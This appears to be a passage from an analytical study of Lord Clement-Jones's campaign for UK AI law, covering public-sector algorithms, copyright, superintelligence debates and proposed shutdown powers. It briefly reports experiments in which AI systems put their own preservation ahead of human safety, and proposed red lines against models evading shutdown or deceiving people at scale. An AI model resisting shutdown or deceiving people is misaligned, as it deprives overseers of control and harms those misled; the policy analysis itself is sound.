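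The Conservatives could have proposed better wording for any of this at committee stage, but did not. Clement-Jones never pointed out the mistakes about the clauses, and at third reading he thanked Effingham for having read the Bill "quite carefully".

### Canada, language models and private employers

Baroness Lane-Fox's warning about the burden of Canada's scheme was the most useful practical objection, partly because she was sympathetic to the Bill. She said the scheme had taken a lot of staff time and training, and asked both Clement-Jones and the government not to add bureaucracy. She also thought the way government buys technology mattered as much as the rules. When she and others set up the Government Digital Service in 2010, procurement was fifth on their list of priorities, and they never reached it.

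Clement-Jones insisted that the scheme was practical, but he gave no figures for its costs, and the Bill had none either.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, raised a problem that the drafting had not fully dealt with: large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can answer the same question differently on different days. They choose each word from a range of likely ones, and adding "please" to a request can change the answer. Suppliers also replace their models and withdraw the old ones, so a public body may be unable to repeat a decision it made a year earlier. He wanted the government to fund its own medium-sized models, whose code and training data it would control.

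Logs kept under the Bill would show what a model had produced for a claimant, but not whether the next person with the same circumstances would get the same result. Clause 8 bans systems that an authority cannot properly assess "in relation to individual outputs", and a court that read this strictly might decide that it ruled out most commercial language models. Clement-Jones welcomed the warning and agreed that the state needed models of its own, but did not say how he thought clause 8 would apply.

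Lord Knight asked why the Bill covered only public authorities, when private companies were using software to hire, manage and fire people. Clement-Jones replied that if the government had reservations about his "limited Bill", it would have more about anything broader. He also said he supported workplace impact assessments, an idea he credited to the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body.

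He returned to the subject in 2025 with an amendment on AI at work (111ZA) to the Employment Rights Bill. The amendment failed, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 places no general duty on employers to assess the algorithms they use on their staff.

### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

While his own Bill was going through the Lords, Clement-Jones also tried to amend the government's data bill, which is better known for a long dispute over copyright. The data bill became law in June 2025 and rewrote the Article 22 safeguards.

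Under the old Article 22, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means only if the decision was necessary for a contract, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly agreed. Since February 2026 the Act has allowed organisations to make such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it. The stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

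Clement-Jones called this "watering down", as did Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* (2025). They are right about the direction, but the change may be smaller for public bodies than for companies, since a department could often say that the law already authorised its decisions.

The Act also makes one improvement by treating a decision as solely automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement. Having an official approve every score without looking at it should therefore no longer be enough to avoid the safeguards. Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat, had worried in the December debate that human oversight could amount to a click at the end of the process. The Information Commissioner's guidance was already similar, but the requirement is now in statute.

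Clement-Jones's amendments to the data bill dealt with "the same sort of issues" as his own Bill, as Lord Knight put it, but they failed on the main points. The Act does not require algorithmic impact assessments or use of the ATRS, and it does not extend the safeguards to decisions that a human genuinely makes with advice from software. However, ministers promised a code of practice from the Information Commissioner on automated decisions, which Clement-Jones welcomed.

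### The rules that bind a public body now

An English council that bought a fraud-scoring tool today would have to follow data protection law. If the tool posed a high risk to people's rights, the council would have to complete a data protection impact assessment, but would not have to publish it. The council would also have to consider the effect on equality, respect claimants' human rights, and act fairly and rationally, as the law requires of any public decision. It would not have to publish an ATRS record. A central government department would, but only because ministers have told it to, and a later government could drop that policy without asking Parliament.

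A claimant who thought the council had acted unlawfully could seek judicial review. Sales (2025), a justice of the Supreme Court, lectured on the ways in which judicial review "is and is not yet adequately suited" to examining automated decisions. The Law Commission has since taken on a project about such public-sector decisions, according to Local Government Lawyer, so some of the Bill's ideas may return with official backing.

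Campaigners are still asking for most of what the Bill contained. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, calls for impact assessments before deployment, regular audits and an independent regulator with enforcement powers. It counts more than 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion. Many of these will be for software that doesn't affect decisions about the public, so the number of contracts can't be compared directly with the 136 published records. One of the paper's forewords is by Allison Gardner, the Labour MP who chairs the APPG on AI with Clement-Jones. She reminds her own government that its 2024 manifesto promised AI legislation and that none has appeared.

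## His case for binding AI law, 2023 to 2026

Clement-Jones now wants a cross-sector AI law, a single statute that would set common duties for the whole economy. His 2018 committee advised against this kind of law "at this stage". On 4 June 2026 he told ministers they had "the legislative moment, the mandate and their own manifesto", and asked why they would not introduce such a law.

Clement-Jones also wants binding rules for the few companies, most of them American or Chinese, that develop the most powerful models. These rules would differ from a cross-sector law, which would mostly affect the many organisations that use AI, such as a bank that scores loan applications. He tends to argue for both at once, but the evidence for one does not always support the other.

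### From a voluntary code to a statute

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 was close to what the 2018 committee had advised. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles and put no statute behind them. Clement-Jones had moved on by then. In March 2024 he spoke in support of an AI (Regulation) Bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, and the same year he published a book on AI governance, *Living with the Algorithm*, with the subtitle *Servant or Master?*

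He had good reason to change his mind, because the technology had changed. The single-task systems that the 2018 committee considered each fell within one regulator's field. The model behind a chatbot may help with a diagnosis, a job advert and a legal letter, and no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for the company that built it.

In a debate on AI risks on 8 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he said that voluntary approaches were failing and that Britain needed "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers". He thought the country had fallen behind the EU, South Korea, Singapore and even China. Singapore is an odd example, since its AI governance framework is mostly voluntary guidance.

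### What the law would require

Clement-Jones has said more about why Britain needs a law than about what should be in it. In January he suggested building on the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which cover risk management, ethical design, testing, training, monitoring and transparency. He also wanted a wider definition of safety that included financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks as well as physical harm. This would cover most of the harms people complain about now, but "reputational" risk is so broad that a law against it could apply to almost anything.

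In his three main speeches in 2026, he did not set out risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and puts heavier duties on risky uses than on harmless ones. He also did not name a regulator. In June he cited strong public support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, but did not say whether it should replace existing regulators, supervise them or fill the gaps between them.

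Lord Clement-Jones answers the claim that regulation slows innovation by arguing that people will not use what they do not trust. "Growth and safety are not mutually exclusive," he told the Lords on 29 January, and without public confidence that AI is under human control, "adoption will stall". Adoption has not stalled so far, though he may still prove right. Three weeks earlier, he had quoted a finding that six in ten engineering employers already use AI.

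### Superintelligence and the red lines

On 29 January the Lords debated whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who had asked for the debate, thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Clement-Jones, whose committee had spent little time on superintelligence in 2018, now called himself "increasingly alarmed".

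The government's policy was to regulate AI at the point of use, leaving each sector's regulator to control how it is applied. His main argument, in the speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), was that this approach "fails fundamentally when facing superintelligence". If a system were cleverer than its regulators in every field, people might lose control of it before anyone used it, so the rules would have to apply during development. This is a strong argument for regulating the companies that train the largest models, but it has little bearing on whether recruiters and insurers need a common AI statute.

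The evidence he offered was weaker. In both January speeches he cited a cyber espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic had detected in September 2025. People had directed that campaign, so it was misuse, not a system escaping control. He also cited a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, that systems had put their own preservation ahead of human safety. That behaviour appeared in experiments, often in scenarios that researchers had invented to provoke it. The results justify more testing, but they don't show how often systems would behave this way in ordinary use.

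Clement-Jones has signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. He told peers that its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. That wording closely resembles a separate statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Signing the Red Lines call commits him to less than his speech suggested, because it asks governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026 but leaves them to decide what the limits should be.

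He also described ControlAI's proposals, which include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. He said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, but did not say whether he agreed with each proposal. He ended by saying that it was "clear what the Government should do", but did not explicitly say that it should seek a moratorium. He left open how a treaty would define superintelligence, who would check compliance, and whether Britain should act if the United States refused.

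He cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a precedent. He said every country had signed it within two years. It came into force in that time, but the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. It also dealt with a limited group of chemicals for which manufacturers were finding substitutes, whereas AI companies regard building more capable systems as the purpose of their work.

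Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, also took the danger seriously. According to Westminster Brief, she thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate while Donald Trump was president. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that a government minister instead argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI.

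Clement-Jones has never ranked loss of control against the harms AI already causes, and his priority seems to depend on the debate. In January he called human control the "fundamental imperative", which suggests it comes first. In June he mentioned Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer who warns about advanced AI, but spent most of his short speech on competition, deregulation and copyright.

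### The manifesto promise

The June debate was on a question from Lord Holmes about the case for a cross-sector AI bill. Clement-Jones accused the government of abandoning a manifesto commitment "without explanation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers had promised binding regulation in 2024 and repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech, but it was missing from the 2026 speech.

Lord Clement-Jones was right that the promise had disappeared, but Labour had not promised a cross-sector law. Its manifesto promised binding regulation of "companies developing the most powerful AI models", as he had quoted in an earlier question recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Ministers could have kept that promise in full and left the rest of the economy to existing regulators. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, also mistook the promise for a cross-sector plan when he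 asked why the government had dropped it, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister replying, did not correct him.

Clement-Jones also cited polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose arguments he had used for his 2024 Bill. It found that 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that 48 per cent rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. He did not give the polling date, sample size or question wording. The 89 per cent figure is still impressive, but the 48 per cent figure helps him less because it falls just short of a majority on the trade-off that ministers say they face.

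He was also worried about the government's planned regulating for growth bill, which would create "sandboxes", schemes that let companies test new products under relaxed rules. The briefing notes to the King's Speech indicated that ministers could permanently disapply the relevant law after a successful trial. Clement-Jones warned of a "Henry VIII power grab", meaning that ministers could change Acts of Parliament by regulation, with much less scrutiny than a bill receives.

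Lloyd said that some laws may need to change because they assume there will always be a person in a vehicle or a crew on a ship. This is a good reason to hold trials, but Parliament could still vote on the permanent change afterwards. The government had not published the bill when they spoke, so neither could cite a clause.

### Copyright

AI developers train their models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. At the end of 2024 the government proposed to let them use this material unless the owner objected. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, resisted with amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have made developers disclose which works they had used, so that owners could ask for payment.

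The Lords, with the support of Clement-Jones and his party, voted for versions of her plan several times in the first half of 2025. The Commons removed it each time, and in June the Lords gave way. The Act required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, but it did not require disclosure by developers. Ministers have since retreated from their original plan. Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, quotes them calling it a "genuine reset moment" and says they suggested that starting with a preferred model had been a mistake.

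In June 2026 Clement-Jones told peers that content owners and AI developers had already made 274 commercial licensing agreements, so it was a myth that legal licensing was impossible. The agreements do show that this material can be licensed, but they are weaker evidence that a small developer could afford a licence or that a novelist would receive much of the money. He also complained that ministers had sidelined even a rule requiring web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, to identify themselves. This is a modest request, since owners cannot enforce their rights against a company they can't identify. With seven minutes of the debate left, Lloyd said only that she feared she would not do justice to the subject.

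Copyright came up again at that autumn's Labour Party conference as a reason not to pass an AI law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law's effect. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owner, but that is not a ban. Copyright law also doesn't stop companies from training models abroad and selling them in Britain.

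### The case against a single law

Lloyd made the government's case in the June debate. AI has so many uses, she said, that the regulators who know each sector are best placed to judge its risks there. The government had written to 19 of them in January, asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation. Data protection law and the Online Safety Act already applied to AI across several sectors. She did not think consistency was always the most important aim, because an energy regulator, unlike others, has to think about carbon emissions.

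The 2018 committee had said much the same, and it is still a reasonable way to deal with AI in hospitals or banks. Its weakness showed when Holmes asked what happened in areas with no competent regulator. Lloyd did not answer the question and spoke instead about balancing consistency and context. Recruitment has no regulator of its own, and Holmes had earlier described software that rejects young people for jobs without their knowledge.

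On 8 January Clement-Jones asked Lord Leong, who answered the debate for the government, whether the sectoral approach gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong said that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. Eighteen months earlier, the manifesto had chosen to regulate the companies that make the models.

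Harper opposed a single AI regulator but supported "a relatively short piece of legislation" requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. That would be a cross-sector AI law, though a limited one, so he and Clement-Jones disagree less than it seemed in the debate. How much they disagree depends largely on whether Clement-Jones wants a new regulator, which he has not made clear. Harper also warned against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act, which took years to pass while the technology changed.

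Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, opposed the whole idea. He said that red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments and penalise "scrappy upstarts". He preferred a framework agreed with the United States as part of trade negotiations. His point about small companies is a serious objection to a cross-sector law, which would apply even to a firm of ten people unless it exempted small firms. It has much less force against rules for the largest developers, who already have many lawyers.

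Young also said that companies have a commercial incentive to be safe, citing Anthropic's referral of its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, drew the opposite conclusion. He said that Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos to the public, but that a company more interested in profit might release such a model.

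### Who leads on what

Clement-Jones is one of several peers pressing for AI law, and on some subjects he mainly supports other people's proposals. Lord Holmes leads on cross-sector law. His AI (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023 and again in March 2025, would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also require companies that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible officer. Clement-Jones has no comparable bill for the private sector, so Holmes's bill is the best guide to what such a law might look like.

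Baroness Kidron leads on copyright. Lord Tarassenko, the crossbencher who raised the problem of unrepeatable chatbot answers in the debate on Clement-Jones's Bill, leads on the future of the AI Security Institute. The institute is a unit inside the technology department, so a later government could close it at short notice. Tarassenko drafted a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body that would test advanced models and advise Parliament as well as ministers, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which of these bills get parliamentary time.

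Tarassenko's plan would make the institute independent, but still only advisory. Clement-Jones wants it to be able to give orders, and in 2026 he found a government bill he could attach the idea to.

### The cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The most exact account of what Clement-Jones wants for advanced AI is in the amendments to the bill that peers had tabled by 26 August, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

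One of his new clauses is the closest he has come to proposing a risk tier. It would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain "frontier" systems, meaning the most advanced ones, and inspect the companies that develop or deploy them. If a system fell short, the institute could order the company to fix it or suspend it. These powers would apply only where the system posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. Ministers would decide which systems counted, using measures such as the computing power used to train them.

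Another clause, which Kidron and the Conservative Baroness Harding of Winscombe also signed, would let ministers take "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. The government would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Operators would have to install equipment for a shutdown and rehearse one, and could face up to two years in prison if they did not.

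Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had already tabled a similar clause in the Commons by early June (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). The Lords version refers to the wrong subsection. It gives operators a right to go to court when ministers use powers under subsection (6), but that subsection sets the criminal penalties, and the powers are in subsection (7).

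Newspapers called this a "kill switch", and the government rejected it in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. This is true of a model that might escape human control. But a shutdown could still protect a British hospital network from a system running in a British data centre, and the clause was written for such cases.

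Clement-Jones also co-signed Kidron's clause on red lines, which goes much further. Providers would have to show that the AI services it covers are "not capable" of crossing any of seven lines, and the institute would have to approve each service before its release in Britain. The lines include evading shutdown, helping hostile groups make chemical or biological weapons, and deceiving people on a large scale. Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model could never do any of these things. Like the 2018 committee's rule on explanation, the clause would keep many useful systems off the market if anyone applied it literally.

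Some of his other amendments would have reduced the bill's burden on companies. They would have presumed that a company meeting a recognised security standard complied with the matching legal duty, and exempted consultants and help desks without privileged access to a client's systems. These amendments are a better reply to Young's complaint about red tape than anything in Clement-Jones's speeches.

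He also proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the bill's dozen sector regulators, whereas his committee had relied on existing regulators. His proposal would have let ministers amend "any other enactment" by regulation to set up the office. Such powers are common when Parliament creates a new body, but he objects to the same kind of power in the sandbox plan.

### The government's October clause

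The government moved some way towards his position on 19 October, when it tabled its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed regulations and a consultation will follow.

Smith (2026), in a critical comment article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, presents the bill's powers as much broader. By Smith's account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. A developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith complains that Parliament would have about a day to examine these powers.

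Both descriptions can be right, because a clause with a narrow purpose can still give ministers wide discretion. The powers Smith describes resemble the inspection and testing that Clement-Jones had asked for in August, though ministers would hold them. They also depend on a link to essential services, so they are much narrower than the general law on powerful models that Labour had promised. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and at the end of the month the government was still preparing a further amendment.

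### International agreement first

By then Andy Burnham was prime minister, and the government had begun to talk about advanced AI much as Clement-Jones had in January. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The Labour MP Liam Byrne published a transcript of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed many of those in *Guardrails for Growth*, a report on AI safety that the Commons business committee had published about two weeks earlier.

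Burnham's remedy was an international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls for four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The government asked AI companies to cooperate with independent testing but did not propose requiring them to.

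Clement-Jones can hardly object to seeking an agreement, since the Red Lines call is for one. But he also wants domestic law, and he has reason to doubt that ministers will bind themselves quickly. In February he asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had already signed. He said in Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) that the convention would place binding duties on the UK to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

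Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a domestic law on advanced AI on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the best models under such a law, and that no country could pass one alone. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Companies give the institute this access voluntarily, and they might be warier of a body that could suspend their products, as Clement-Jones proposes. But a company could also withdraw voluntary access whenever it had something to hide.

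On the wider risk, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain does not, so having one may add fairly little to the share of releases delayed or withheld, although the figures do not show whether the affected models were important. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true, but Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company that disliked the terms would lose less by staying away.
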